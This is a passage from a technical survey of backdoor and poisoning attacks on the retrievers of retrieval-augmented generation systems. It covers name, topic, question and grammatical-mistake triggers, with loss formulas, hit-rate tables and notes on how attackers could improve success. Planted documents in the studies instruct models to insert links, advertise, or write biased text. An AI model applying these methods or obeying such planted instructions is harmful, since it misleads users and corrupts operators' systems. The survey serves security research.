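Chaudhari and colleagues tested this idea on 198 words from the vocabulary of MS MARCO queries. For each word, they trained a linear classifier to tell 50 queries that contained it from 50 that did not. The classifier separated the two groups almost perfectly for nearly every word, which made it useless as a predictor. That is unsurprising if they tested the classifier on its training queries, because Contriever vectors have 768 dimensions, and a flat boundary in that many dimensions can split 100 points in almost any way.

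They used the distance between the average vectors of the two groups instead. Then they ran the retrieval attack for every word and compared its success with the distance. The distance predicted success reasonably well, especially when it was very large or very small, so it can identify strong and hopeless candidates but is less reliable for words in between. Computing it requires only the query encoder and some sample queries. An attacker could therefore screen a long list of names without optimising any passages.

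The trial also suggests that the high hit rates in the earlier table may not hold for other words. Chaudhari and colleagues counted a word as viable if its attack succeeded more than once, a threshold they chose because it split the 198 words roughly in half. The attack therefore succeeded once or not at all for about half the words, on a test that the hand-picked names would have passed easily. Many words in a query vocabulary are not names, so the failure rate for names alone could be much lower, but the appendix does not report it separately or list the words that failed. Among the named triggers, the clearest poor result is "LeBron James" on DPR.

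The distance has two limitations as a measure of a name's effect. First, queries that contain "Xbox" are mostly about games, while the comparison queries are about anything, so part of the distance comes from the subject and would remain without the name. Second, the distance is an average, so it doesn't measure spread. Two words can have equal distances even if the queries for one are close together and those for the other are scattered, and scattered queries are harder to match with a single passage. Compactness mattered a good deal in *AgentPoison*. A better test would probably compare each query with and without the name, as the loss does, and check whether the shifts point in a consistent direction.

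### Surnames, misspellings and namesakes

The published tests use only one form of the name. They do not cover "James" or "LeBron" alone, a misspelling, or a description such as "the Lakers forward", though users vary what they type. A variant should work to the extent that it shifts the query vector in a similar way. "LeBron" probably has nearly the same effect as the full name, since few other people have it, while "James" alone could refer to many people. Misspellings break a name into unfamiliar tokens. The closest available evidence is from *AgentPoison*, where inserted letters made the trigger much less effective, but that trigger was not a name.

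The opposite problem is that one name can refer to several things. "Amazon" is a company, a river and a rainforest, so a test set chosen by the word alone may mix questions about all three. An attacker who wants to discredit the company gains nothing when the document is retrieved for a question about the river. Encoders take the surrounding words into account, so the shift may differ between the company and the river, but *Phantom* does not report results for them separately.

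A related name could also trigger the backdoor. A document tuned to "Xbox" might be retrieved for questions about "PlayStation", which has a similar meaning. Randomly chosen ordinary questions would rarely reveal this, so a fair test of selectivity would use questions about competing brands or, when the trigger is an athlete's name, about teammates.

### A trial on Nvidia's Chat with RTX

Chaudhari and colleagues also tested name triggers on Chat with RTX, an Nvidia application that runs a RAG system over a user's own files. Its retriever is undisclosed, and it fetches four documents by default. The researchers optimised their document for Contriever, using MS MARCO queries, and added it to the application's default gaming collection. When they asked questions containing "Xbox", the planted document ranked first and the answers criticised the brand, as the document instructed.

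Phantom's second test used about 50,000 emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, with "credit" as the trigger. A question containing that word brought up the planted document, and the application revealed the retrieved emails in its answer. A question about finance tips without the word did not. The second question is a useful control because its subject is close to that of the first, but it is only one question.

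The success is surprising because planted documents transferred poorly between retrievers in the laboratory. Nvidia's undisclosed retriever may resemble Contriever. The collections were also much smaller than MS MARCO, which would leave fewer good passages for the planted one to outrank, especially in the gaming set. The trial shows that a name can work as a trigger in a real application even when the attacker does not know the retriever. Chaudhari and colleagues give only a few example questions and no hit rate, so the trial doesn't show how reliably the trigger works. They reported the attack to Nvidia.

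### Later tests and newer retrievers

Later work suggests that the results on Contriever may not be typical. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, attacked nine embedding models with passages aimed at queries about one concept, such as a public figure or Harry Potter. They found Contriever unusually vulnerable and warned that it does not represent other models. Models that score by dot product were generally more vulnerable than those that use cosine similarity.

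The earlier example shows one likely reason. With the name present, the planted passage at (0, 0, 7) has a dot product of 7 with the query, against 6 for the legitimate villain passage, largely because its vector is long. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the planted passage scores 0.41 and the villain passage 0.87. To rank first under cosine similarity, the planted passage must be closer to what users ask about the name, or the attacker must choose a name that shifts the query further.

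Ben-Tov and Sharif still found concept attacks effective. In one test, a single planted passage reached the top ten for more than 65% of the queries about the concept that were not used to craft it. More generally, they could reach the top results for most such queries by planting passages equal to no more than 0.0001% of the collection, or eight passages in 8 million. Their method maximises similarity to the average query about the concept and, unlike the loss in *Phantom*, does not subtract similarity to other queries. The experiments therefore show how easily a passage can rank highly for questions about a public figure, but they do not require it to stay out of the results for other queries.

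An independent benchmark contradicts the results reported in *Phantom*. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran 13 attacks on 15 datasets in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, and *Phantom* had a success rate of zero on every dataset. It failed at retrieval, which they scored with F1, a measure that combines the share of retrieved passages that are planted with the share of planted passages that are retrieved. One planted passage in a list of five would give 0.33 for that query, but *Phantom* averaged between 0.00 and 0.01. The datasets included MS MARCO, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, on which Chaudhari and colleagues had reported hit rates of 83% to 100%.

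The gap is too large to be due to chance. The attack is sensitive to both the retriever and the name, so a different choice of either could explain much of the gap, as could a mistake in reproducing the method. Until the conflict is resolved, the figures from *Phantom* are best read as showing what the attack can achieve with a well-chosen name and a vulnerable retriever.

The benchmark also suggests that famous names have a disadvantage as triggers. When Zhang and colleagues added more passages with correct answers to Natural Questions, *AgentPoison*'s success rate fell from 99% to 5%. Extra good passages raise c(q), the score that the planted passage has to beat. A celebrity attracts more queries than an obscure person, but usually has more written about them too, and the attacker's document has to outrank all but a few of those texts.

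Newer embedding models are still vulnerable to planted passages. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* reports nearly 100% retrieval across 11 benchmarks and eight models, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, Voyage AI's voyage-3.5-lite and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The attacker only needs to be able to send texts to the embedding service, and the attack costs as little as $0.21 per target query on OpenAI's models. But each passage targets one known question, which is easier than making a passage appear for every question that mentions LeBron James and no others.

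## Topics as triggers: BadRAG and the Alzheimer's and nutrition experiments

An attacker trying to influence answers about Republican politics can't rely on one name, because people word their questions differently. In *BadRAG* (2024), Xue and colleagues collected keywords that occur often in Republican news outlets or related Wikipedia articles, then tried to make any query containing one of them retrieve a planted passage. Clop and Teglia (2024) trained a retriever on whole questions about a topic without specifying keywords. Both attacks use a topic as the trigger, but BadRAG depends on listed words, while Clop and Teglia's retriever may respond to the subject itself.

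### Why one passage cannot cover a list of keywords

BadRAG leaves the retriever unmodified. When Xue and colleagues optimised a single passage for the whole list of trigger keywords, it did poorly, because queries with different keywords have rather different vectors and a passage has only one.

Extending the basketball example from the previous sections shows this. There, a name shifted the query by one unit, and a planted passage whose vector had length 7 and pointed along the shift scored 7, which beat the best legitimate passage at 6. Suppose every keyword shifts the query by one unit in its own direction, and the attacker can't find wording that gives a passage a vector longer than 7. The best single passage's vector then points midway between the shifts.

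| Keywords the passage has to serve | Its score with any one of them | Beats the legitimate passage at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 7.0 | Yes |
| Two with similar shifts (cosine 0.8) | 6.6 | Yes |
| Two with unrelated shifts (cosine 0) | 4.9 | No |
| Four with unrelated shifts | 3.5 | No |

With n unrelated keywords, the score is 7/√n, which is only 1.1 for 40 keywords. The second row suggests a solution, since keywords with similar shifts can share a passage with little loss in score.

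BadRAG uses this. The program first optimises a separate passage for every keyword. It then sorts these passages into clusters with similar vectors, takes the central passage of each cluster and optimises it again for all the keywords in the cluster. For a cluster of keywords T and ordinary questions q, the loss is

$$L(p) = -\log \frac{\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} e^{s(q \oplus t,\,p)}}{\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} e^{s(q \oplus t,\,p)} + \sum_{i} e^{s(q_i,\,p)}}$$

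averaged over the questions. This is the contrastive loss with the average over the cluster's keywords in place of a single match.

Clustering matters more because the formula averages exponentials, so one very high score can make up for several low ones. Scores of 10 and 2 for two keywords give a lower loss than scores of 7 and 7. But if the legitimate passage scores 6, the adversarial passage outranks it for only one keyword with the first pair and for both with the second. This matters little within a tight cluster, because keywords with similar shifts can't have very different scores. Over a long and varied list, minimising the same loss could produce a passage that scores very high for only a few keywords.

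Xue and colleagues compared the two versions with different numbers of planted passages:

| Planted passages | Hit rate, optimised for the whole list | Hit rate, optimised for clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.6% | 98.2% |
| 50 | 67.8% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 69.4% | 100% |
| 200 | 71.5% | 100% |

BadRAG does not state k for this comparison, but it also reports 98.2% for k = 1 with Contriever on Natural Questions. Without clustering, the last 150 passages added less than four points, presumably because most of them covered keywords that other passages already covered.

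The clustered attack needs very few passages. In a test with Donald Trump as the topic, Xue and colleagues used 40 keywords and ten passages. They describe ten passages as 0.04% of the collection. That is right for SQuAD, a question-answering dataset with 23,215 passages, but their Natural Questions collection had 2.6 million, so ten passages were about 0.0004% of it.

### Hit rates by retriever

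In their main retrieval test, Xue and colleagues attacked three retrievers, using Republican politics as the topic. The table gives hit rates for questions with a keyword and false activation rates for questions without one.

| Retriever | Collection | Keyword, k = 1 | Keyword, k = 10 | Keyword, k = 50 | No keyword, k = 1 | No keyword, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Natural Questions | 98.2% | 99.9% | 100% | 0.21% | 1.92% |
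| Contriever | MS MARCO | 98.7% | 99.1% | 100% | 0.05% | 1.34% |
| Contriever | SQuAD | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 0.19% | 1.97% |
| ANCE | Natural Questions | 61.6% | 74.9% | 85.5% | 0.14% | 0.57% |
| ANCE | MS MARCO | 16.3% | 29.6% | 41.6% | 0.03% | 0.19% |
| ANCE | SQuAD | 63.9% | 81.5% | 97.1% | 0.13% | 0.63% |
| DPR | Natural Questions | 13.9% | 16.9% | 35.6% | 0% | 0.17% |
| DPR | MS MARCO | 22.8% | 35.7% | 83.8% | 0% | 0.40% |
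| DPR | SQuAD | 21.6% | 42.9% | 91.4% | 0.06% | 0.24% |

The near-perfect results all come from Contriever, which Ben-Tov and Sharif later found to be unusually vulnerable. Against DPR, the same attack ranked a planted passage first for only about one in seven questions from Natural Questions. False activation rates are low throughout, and they are lowest where the attack is least effective.

The table also shows that DPR, trained on Natural Questions, and ANCE, trained on MS MARCO, were each hardest to attack on their own training data, a pattern Xue and colleagues do not comment on. In *Phantom*, too, further training on MS MARCO made Contriever harder to attack on that collection. Training on a set of questions raises the scores of their correct passages, which probably makes those passages harder to outrank. If so, operators who train a retriever on their own users' questions get some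 protection from planted passages, provided the training data is clean.

### Keywords in arbitrary questions

Xue and colleagues made the triggered questions for this test by inserting keywords at random into existing benchmark questions. For example, they might have added "Red States" to a question about where a film was shot. This mainly tests the word list. The hit rates show that a listed word can outweigh the rest of a question, but they are weaker evidence about the questions people actually ask about Republican politics. The other words in a real question also concern the topic and may bring the query closer to the planted passage. But the collection probably also contains good passages on that topic, which would be harder to outrank. The tests in *Phantom* were more realistic in this respect because they used real queries.

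A word list can also miss relevant questions and match irrelevant ones. "Should states be allowed to ban abortion?" concerns a central issue in Republican politics but may not contain any listed word, while "What is a trump card in bridge?" contains one but isn't about politics. A longer list would catch more relevant questions, but it would need more passages and would probably match more irrelevant questions too. Relying on particular words also helps defenders, because removing the keyword from a query usually keeps the planted passage out of the results.

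A second set of tests was closer to ordinary use. ChatGPT wrote 300 open-ended queries for each of three topics, such as "Analyze Trump's immigration policy", and the planted passages contained real but one-sided articles. BadRAG reports the tone of the answers rather than the hit rate. With GPT-4, negative answers rose from 0.2% to 72% for Donald Trump, from 3% to 79% for TikTok and from 0% to 30% for "Chinese". An answer can hardly change unless the retriever returns a planted passage, so the hit rates for the first two topics must have been at least about 70%.

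The low figure for "Chinese" could have two causes. Xue and colleagues suggest that language models are hard to steer into negative statements about race because the subject is so prominent in their training data. The retriever might also have missed many of the queries, since "Chinese" can refer to a language, a cuisine or a nationality. Another of their results supports the first explanation. When the planted articles were positive, GPT-4's positive answers on the same topic rose from 52% to 95%. About nine in ten of the answers that had not been positive became positive, so the planted passages must have reached most of the queries.

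### Training a retriever on Alzheimer's disease and nutrition

In Clop and Teglia's backdoor, the victim fine-tunes a retriever on a dataset from the attacker. Clop and Teglia trained only the query encoder, as developers often do, so the single planted document's vector stayed fixed while training moved the vectors of questions about the topic toward it.

They chose two medical topics because a medical collection would already contain genuine documents about them, which would compete with the planted one. Alzheimer's disease is a narrow topic, and questions about it contain an obvious keyword, while nutrition is much broader and has no such keyword. For comparison, they used ChatGPT to write a small set of documents on each topic and planted them in a collection searched by the unmodified retriever. The table gives hit rates on NFCorpus, a medical collection of 3,633 documents, and on HotpotQA,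 which has more than 5 million.

| Topic | Collection | Attack | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | NFCorpus | Planted documents only | 63% | 86% | 95% | 99% |
| Alzheimer's disease | NFCorpus | Backdoored retriever | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Alzheimer's disease | HotpotQA | Planted documents only | 17% | 61% | 78% | 91% |
| Alzheimer's disease | HotpotQA | Backdoored retriever | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
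| Nutrition | NFCorpus | Planted documents only | 14% | 25% | 37% | 46% |
| Nutrition | NFCorpus | Backdoored retriever | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Nutrition | HotpotQA | Planted documents only | 6% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Nutrition | HotpotQA | Backdoored retriever | 98% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

On NFCorpus with k = 1, the planted documents' score fell by 49 points when the topic changed from Alzheimer's disease to the broader topic of nutrition, while the backdoored retriever's fell by three. The planted documents on Alzheimer's disease often ranked just below the top result, so most of the misses disappeared when the retriever returned more results. For nutrition, more than half of the questions had no planted document even among the first 20 results.

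The size of the collection made little difference for nutrition. HotpotQA is over a thousand times larger than NFCorpus, yet the two had nearly the same hit rates at k = 5 and at k = 20. The main obstacle was probably that the planted documents resembled only some of the nutrition questions.

### Why breadth hurts planted documents more

A planted document has one vector, and questions about a broad topic are spread out. If q₁ to qₙ are the vectors of the topic's questions, v is the document's vector and all of them have length 1, the average similarity between the document and the questions is

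$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \cdot v = \bar{q}\cdot v \le \lVert \bar{q} \rVert, \qquad \lVert \bar{q} \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} q_i \cdot q_j$$

Here q̄ is the average of the question vectors. The right-hand formula gives its squared length, which equals the average similarity over all pairs of questions. The more the questions differ, the lower the maximum average score for any single document. If the questions have an average similarity of 0.81, the best document averages 0.9. If their average similarity is 0.25, it averages 0.5, and a genuine document that scores 0.7 with its own question would usually beat it. Questions about Alzheimer's disease are probably close together because they share a word and a subject. Questions about salt, vitamins and weight loss are all about nutrition, but each has its own well-matched documents.

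Training removes the ceiling because it moves the questions' vectors. Suppose two nutrition questions have the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the planted document has (0, 0, 1). Before training, the document scores 0 with both. The query encoder can learn to move both questions close to (0, 0, 1), where the document scores nearly 1 with each. It only needs to tell nutrition questions from other questions, and the language model underlying any modern encoder already represents subjects well enough for that. A broad topic may need more varied training examples, but Clop and Teglia do not say how many they used or where their questions came from.

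The nutrition results on NFCorpus fit this account. The hit rate was 97% at every k from 1 to 20, so for the other 3% of questions the planted document ranked outside the top 20. The encoder seems to have moved the embeddings of nearly all the questions close to the planted document and left the rest about where they were.

An attacker could probably do better than these planted documents. Clop and Teglia did not optimise them or use BadRAG's method of assigning each passage a part of the topic. That method raises the best result an attacker can achieve, because each passage has to match only similar questions. A later attack, *Topic-FlipRAG* (2025), also works without modifying the retriever. *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as altering a limited number of existing documents to change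 the opinions expressed in answers to related questions. A fairer comparison with the trained backdoor would use optimised documents, each covering part of a subject as broad as nutrition.

### From a topic to an answer

Topic triggers have an advantage that hit rates don't measure, which is that the attacker knows what triggered queries will be about and can write a document that suits them. Clop and Teglia's document on Alzheimer's disease contained an instruction to include a link, and their document on nutrition contained one to advertise a food delivery service. Language models followed these instructions more often than similar ones in an earlier test that were unrelated to the question. Clop and Teglia think the match in subject explains the difference. They expect a trigger like a grammatical mistake to lose this advantage, since the attacker cannot infer the query's subject from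 it.

When the retriever was backdoored, the complete attack on nutrition questions succeeded 91% to 100% of the time with Llama-3 and Mistral. With planted documents alone, it succeeded 15% to 44% of the time across all three language models tested. The third model, Vicuna, complied less often. For Alzheimer's questions on NFCorpus, the backdoored retriever always returned the planted document first, but Vicuna included the link in 75% of answers when given three documents and in only 17% when given ten.

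### Questions just outside the topic

A retriever that returns the planted document for every medical question would also score close to 100% on questions about Alzheimer's disease. Showing that a backdoor is specific to a topic requires testing questions on related topics, such as Parkinson's disease or other forms of dementia.

Neither 2024 study reports such a test. Apart from one example about Biden, Xue and colleagues give no results for questions about Democrats. They measured their low false activation rates on ordinary benchmark questions, few of which are likely to be about politics.

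Clop and Teglia measured precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, on benign questions. On NFCorpus with k = 1, it was 52% after clean fine-tuning, 52% with the nutrition backdoor and 51% with the Alzheimer's one. On HotpotQA, it was 82% in all three cases. These results make it unlikely that either backdoor fires for medical questions in general, but they don't rule out a smaller number of false activations, because about half of the top results on NFCorpus were irrelevant even without a backdoor, and precision doesn't change when a planted document replaces an irrelevant one.

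The legitimate training pairs probably determine how far the backdoor spreads. Pairs that match questions about Parkinson's disease with the right documents keep those questions away from the planted document. Without such pairs, the loss does little to stop neighbouring questions from moving towards it along with the Alzheimer's ones. An attacker could add these pairs deliberately to make the backdoor more precise.

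It is also unclear whether the retriever learned the word "Alzheimer", the subject or both, since the Alzheimer's questions contained the word. A question that describes the disease without naming it would help to separate these possibilities, as would a question about the life of Alois Alzheimer, the doctor the disease is named after. The nutrition experiment is better evidence for a learned topic, because no single word would have been enough to reach 97%. But a broad topic has no clear boundary, so someone has to decide whether "Is coffee bad for the heart?" is about nutrition, and both the hit rate and the false activation rate depend on that decision.

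### Backdoors tied to social groups

Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025), in *Your RAG is Unfair*, did test neighbouring queries. Their attack, BiasRAG, makes a RAG system write stereotyped or insulting text about one social group while treating other groups normally. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) classifies BiasRAG as a fairness attack and contrasts it with BRRA, which plants biased documents without modifying the retriever.

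BiasRAG's trigger requires a query that concerns the chosen group and contains an added token such as "cf" or "mn". Training combines three losses. The first moves queries that meet both conditions toward words that express the bias. The second keeps queries about other groups close to their proper documents even when the token is present, and the third does the same for queries about the chosen group without the token. The attacker also plants biased documents in the collection.

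The table shows how much more often the attacked system's outputs contained biased words than those of a clean system.

| Query | Open-ended text | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen group, with the token | 90% | 75% |
| Other groups, with the token | 7% | 13% |
| Chosen group, without the token | 22% | 15% |

When the chosen group was Jews, the rates for three kinds of bias were 83% to 89%, compared with 6% to 10% for Sikhs, Muslims and Hindus. Training can apparently separate subjects that are close in meaning, at least when the attacker includes the neighbouring subjects in the training data. Clop and Teglia describe no loss of this kind in their training, though their backdoor might be equally selective.

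The results don't show that a group's name would work as a trigger by itself. Bagwe and colleagues describe the trigger as conceptual and suggest that an ordinary phrase could replace the rare token, but the tokens they list for their experiments are "cf", "mn", "st" and "ans", which ordinary users would not type. In the last row, which applies to users who simply ask about the group, the system still produced more biased text than a clean system.

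With the planted documents but no trained backdoor, the rate for open-ended text was 59% with the token and 49% without it. Adding the trained backdoor changed these rates to 90% and 22%. The documents alone made answers about the group more biased whether or not the token was present, and the training made the effect depend much more on the token.

With k = 5, the retriever returned the planted document for 73.5% of triggered queries about religion, which is lower than the share of biased outputs. The altered encoder may also have favoured biased documents already in the collection. On clean queries, the retriever's accuracy for k = 5 fell from 90% to 82%, a loss that a careful operator might notice.

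### Attacks on specified questions

Some recent attacks are triggered by particular questions, a much narrower target than a topic. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu and colleagues classify retriever attacks by what activates them and list two of this kind, DisarmRAG and CAREAttack. The trigger is the whole question, which the attacker specifies, so the attacker has to know in advance what users will ask.

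*DisarmRAG* (2025) changes a retriever's weights so that chosen questions retrieve an instruction meant to stop the language model from correcting false information in its context. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in tests with six language models and three question-answering benchmarks.

Liu and colleagues' CAREAttack changes the retriever by calculating an edit to a small part of its weights, about 1.6% in Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, one of the two models they tested. For each of 100 questions per dataset, they planted five passages supporting a false answer. The table shows how many of these passages, on average, appeared in that model's top five results.

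| Dataset | Unmodified retriever | Edited retriever |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 4.72 | 5.00 |
| Natural Questions | 2.65 | 4.93 |
| MS MARCO | 1.87 | 4.84 |

The unmodified retriever already returned many of the planted passages because they were about the question, so the edit could add almost nothing on HotpotQA. In the nutrition experiment, by contrast, most questions had no planted document in the top 20. The difference shows how much easier an attack becomes when the attacker knows the question.

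Narrow targets create a different problem when there are many of them. The edit is a change ΔW to a weight matrix, and for each question i it should satisfy

$$\Delta W\,k_i \approx r_i$$

where kᵢ is the question's representation inside the model and rᵢ is the change in output that would bring it closer to its planted passages. If two questions have nearly the same k but need different r, no single ΔW can satisfy both. In BadRAG, by contrast, the difficulty is that different queries need to reach the same passage. Liu and colleagues separate conflicting questions into groups, calculate an edit for each group and combine the edits after removing the parts that oppose one another. The grouping made little difference for 100 questions from Natural Questions, where assigning them to groups at random lowered the average only from 5.00 to 4.93 before a later step that repairs the retriever's normal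 behaviour. Conflicts would probably be more common among many similar questions on one topic, each with its own false answer.

Liu and colleagues report that other questions were hardly affected, since the average number of correct passages in the top five changed by at most 0.021 for the edited retrievers. In this average, gains for some questions can cancel losses for others. It is also not a false activation rate, because it doesn't count how often a planted passage appears for the wrong question.

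They also do not test rewordings of the 100 questions. An encoder gives similar questions similar vectors, so an edit made for "is ira same as 403b", one of their test questions about American retirement accounts, would probably also affect "Are an IRA and a 403(b) the same thing?" The real trigger may therefore be a small group of similar questions around each chosen one, and the size of that group would determine how many users the attack could reach.

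## Grammatical mistakes and phrasing style as triggers

A trigger can also be how a user writes, regardless of the topic. Long and colleagues used grammatical mistakes as triggers in *Whispers in Grammars* (2024), published at the COLM conference in 2025 as *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers*. Mistakes suit an attacker who wants to reach many people, because users make them unintentionally and on every subject. Attacks on text classifiers have also used sentence structure and literary style as triggers, but nobody seems to have published a retrieval backdoor that uses either.

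### Teaching a retriever to match mistakes with mistakes

Long and colleagues took the mistakes they used as triggers from NUCLE, a collection of about 59,800 sentences from essays by learners of English, in which annotators had marked 27 types of error. From the corrections they built a list of 1,037 entries that turn correct wording into mistakes, for instance by dropping "the" or changing it to "a". A program then inserted errors into other texts, choosing each replacement about as often as the students had made that mistake. An error rate of 10% limited how many errors a sentence could receive.

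They put errors into both sides of 20% of the training pairs. Then they picked 10,000 random passages from a Wikipedia collection of 21 million, inserted errors into them, and added the results to the collection as the attacker's passages.

In their example, the user asks "How tall is the actor who plays Hagrid in Harry Potter?" and the retriever returns a passage about the casting of Robbie Coltrane. When the user writes "actors" for "actor" and "during" for "in", the retriever returns a skirt advertisement that also contains mistakes.

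In simplified form, the score after such training has two parts, one for the subject and a bonus that applies only when both the question and the passage contain mistakes. The size of the bonus determines what the attacker can get retrieved:

| Passage | Error-free question | Faulty question, bonus of 4 | Faulty question, bonus of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct passage, no mistakes | 6 | 6 | 6 |
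| Faulty passage on a related subject | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Faulty skirt advertisement | 0 | 4 | 7 |

With the smaller bonus, a planted passage still needs some connection to the question. This seems to fit one example from Long and colleagues, in which the question "What college do John Nash went to?" retrieved a faulty passage about a student called Adam and an internship at NASA. Another example looks more like the last column, since a faulty question about Jessica Simpson's husband retrieved a passage about the DVD commentary for a television episode.

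### Hit rates on five sets of questions

The table gives the share of questions for which a planted passage appeared in the results. The retriever was DPR.

| Question set | Training questions | Clean retriever, error-free questions, k = 5 | Backdoored retriever, error-free questions, k = 5 | Backdoored retriever, faulty questions, k = 5 | Backdoored retriever, faulty questions, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
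| Natural Questions | 58,900 | 0.53% | 0.53% | 18.92% | 46.04% |
| WebQuestions | 2,400 | 0.05% | 0.30% | 12.50% | 35.29% |
| TREC | 1,100 | 0.14% | 0.43% | 8.79% | 31.12% |
| TriviaQA | 60,400 | 0.11% | 0.79% | 41.89% | 73.49% |
| SQuAD | 70,100 | 0.20% | 1.46% | 52.22% | 74.02% |

Planted passages made up 0.048% of the collection, so five passages drawn at random would include one about 0.24% of the time. The clean retriever's rate was close to that. The 18.92% rate on Natural Questions is about 80 times the random rate, even though the planted passages were on random subjects.

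The false activation rate rose on every set except Natural Questions. The increases were small in absolute terms, about five questions out of 2,000 on WebQuestions. On SQuAD the rate was seven times that of the clean retriever, and it reached 6.12% with k = 50.

The hit rates rise with the size of the training set. If Long and colleagues trained a separate retriever on each set, the TREC retriever was trained on only about 220 poisoned pairs and the SQuAD retriever on about 14,000. Question length may also affect the hit rates, because a 10% error rate allows more mistakes in TriviaQA's long questions than in WebQuestions' short ones.

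The number of planted passages seems to matter as well as their share. In an earlier version of the study, *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Passage Retrievers for Disseminating Misinformation*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) ran some tests on WebQuestions with 100 planted passages among 210,000, the same share as before. The hit rate for k = 5 was 6.59%, about half the rate in the full collection. This is probably because the bonus for shared mistakes is often too small to get a passage on a distant subject retrieved, and 100 random passages cover few subjects. If the retriever had ignored the subject of a faulty question, 100 passages should have worked as well as 10,000.

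In the same small test, Long and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia passages with 100 film reviews, and the hit rate rose to 9.10%. This is the study's closest test of spam, because a spammer might plant text like these reviews rather than encyclopedia text with errors added. The result suggests that the planted text need not resemble the rest of the collection. However, the questions may have raised the hit rate if many of them were about actors and other celebrities.

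### Would a clean retriever do the same?

The main results don't include how often a clean retriever returns faulty passages for faulty questions. Without this baseline, one can't tell how much of the hit rate comes from the poisoned training, since an ordinary encoder might already place text with mistakes near other text with mistakes. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) found that unpoisoned retrievers favour surface features such as short documents and literal matches, sometimes over passages that contain the answer.

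In an appendix, Long and colleagues make the comparison for a different retriever, Contriever, which they trained for only 1,000 steps. The appendix table gives hit rates for questions with grammatical mistakes.

| Results counted (k) | Clean retriever | Backdoored retriever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38% | 3.19% |
| 3 | 0.87% | 5.94% |
| 5 | 1.56% | 8.86% |
| 10 | 3.45% | 15.90% |
| 25 | 8.86% | 35.54% |

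Poisoned training raised the hit rate by a factor of four to eight, so the backdoor does have an effect. With k = 5, it accounts for about 7.3 of the 8.86 percentage points. If the proportions were the same for DPR, roughly 3 of the 19 points on Natural Questions would have occurred without an attack. That is only a guess, because the appendix doesn't identify the collection used or the number of passages planted in it.

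The backdoor also reduced Contriever's retrieval performance on error-free questions more than DPR's. The share of correct passages Contriever found in its top 100 results fell from 81.5% to 76.9%.

A more serious weakness of the design is that a program generated the faulty questions from the same list of replacements it had used on the training pairs and the planted passages, so the retriever was tested on exactly the kinds of mistake it had been trained on. Real queries also contain spelling mistakes, missing words and strings of keywords with no grammar. Long and colleagues repeated the attack with mistakes from a second collection, which they describe as the work of native speakers, and the hit rate was slightly lower. This changed the source of the replacements, but the questions were still artificial.

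Natural Questions allows an indirect check of whether real mistakes trigger the backdoor as well as generated ones, because its questions come from real Google searches and some presumably contain mistakes. If real mistakes worked as well, the backdoored retriever should return planted passages for the supposedly error-free questions more often than the clean retriever does. The two rates were identical at k = 5. At k = 50, they were 2.33% for the backdoored retriever and 2.08% for the clean one, a gap we would expect if about 0.6% of the questions contained a mistake that triggered the backdoor. Either these questions are unusually well written, or real mistakes trigger the backdoor much less often than generated ones. Testing queries with mistakes from a search log would settle this.

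### The choice of negatives

The choice of negatives, the passages that training pushes away from each question, changed the hit rate more than anything else in the study. The attacker poisons the data, but the victim makes this choice. In-batch negatives are the correct passages for other questions in the same training batch. Hard negatives are passages that a word-matching search ranks highly for the question but that do not contain the answer.

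Long and colleagues compared several mixtures on WebQuestions. In two of them, they also removed the faulty passages from the in-batch negatives, which a victim would not know to do. All rates are for k = 5.

| In-batch negatives | Hard negatives | Faulty passages among the negatives | Hit rate, faulty questions | False activation rate, error-free questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 127 | 0 | Left in | 3.45% | 0.10% |
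| 127 | 0 | Removed | 8.42% | 1.03% |
| 63 | 64 | Left in | 10.33% | 0.25% |
| 127 | 128 | Left in | 12.50% | 0.30% |
| 63 | 64 | Removed | 50.10% | 7.19% |
| 0 | 128 | None to remove | 59.94% | 14.47% |

Their explanation is that hard negatives come from the clean collection and therefore contain no inserted mistakes. Suppose a retriever looked only at mistakes, not at the subject. If about 25 of its 127 in-batch negatives contained mistakes, it could not distinguish the correct passage from those 25. The fraction inside the contrastive loss could then be no higher than 1/26, or about 0.04, unless the retriever also learned the subject. When none of the negatives contain mistakes, the mistakes alone can bring the fraction close to 1, so the retriever can largely ignore the subject of a faulty question, which is what the attacker needs.

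This can't be the whole explanation, because removing the faulty passages had a modest effect without hard negatives (3.45% to 8.42%) and a very large one with them (10.33% to 50.10%). In-batch negatives are usually about a different subject, which is enough to rule them out, so the mistakes add little. A hard negative has much the same subject as the correct passage, so a difference in grammar is a valuable clue.

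The same reasoning probably explains the false activations. With hard negatives only, a faulty passage never serves as a negative for an error-free question, so training doesn't penalize the retriever for scoring faulty passages highly whatever the question. With k = 50, planted passages appeared for 40.85% of error-free questions, which users would probably notice.

An accuracy test would not reveal this. The retriever trained only on hard negatives had the correct passage in its top five for 60.2% of error-free questions, compared with 59.5% for the clean retriever. The planted passages appeared alongside the correct ones and mostly did not displace them, so the operator would have to look at what else was in the results.

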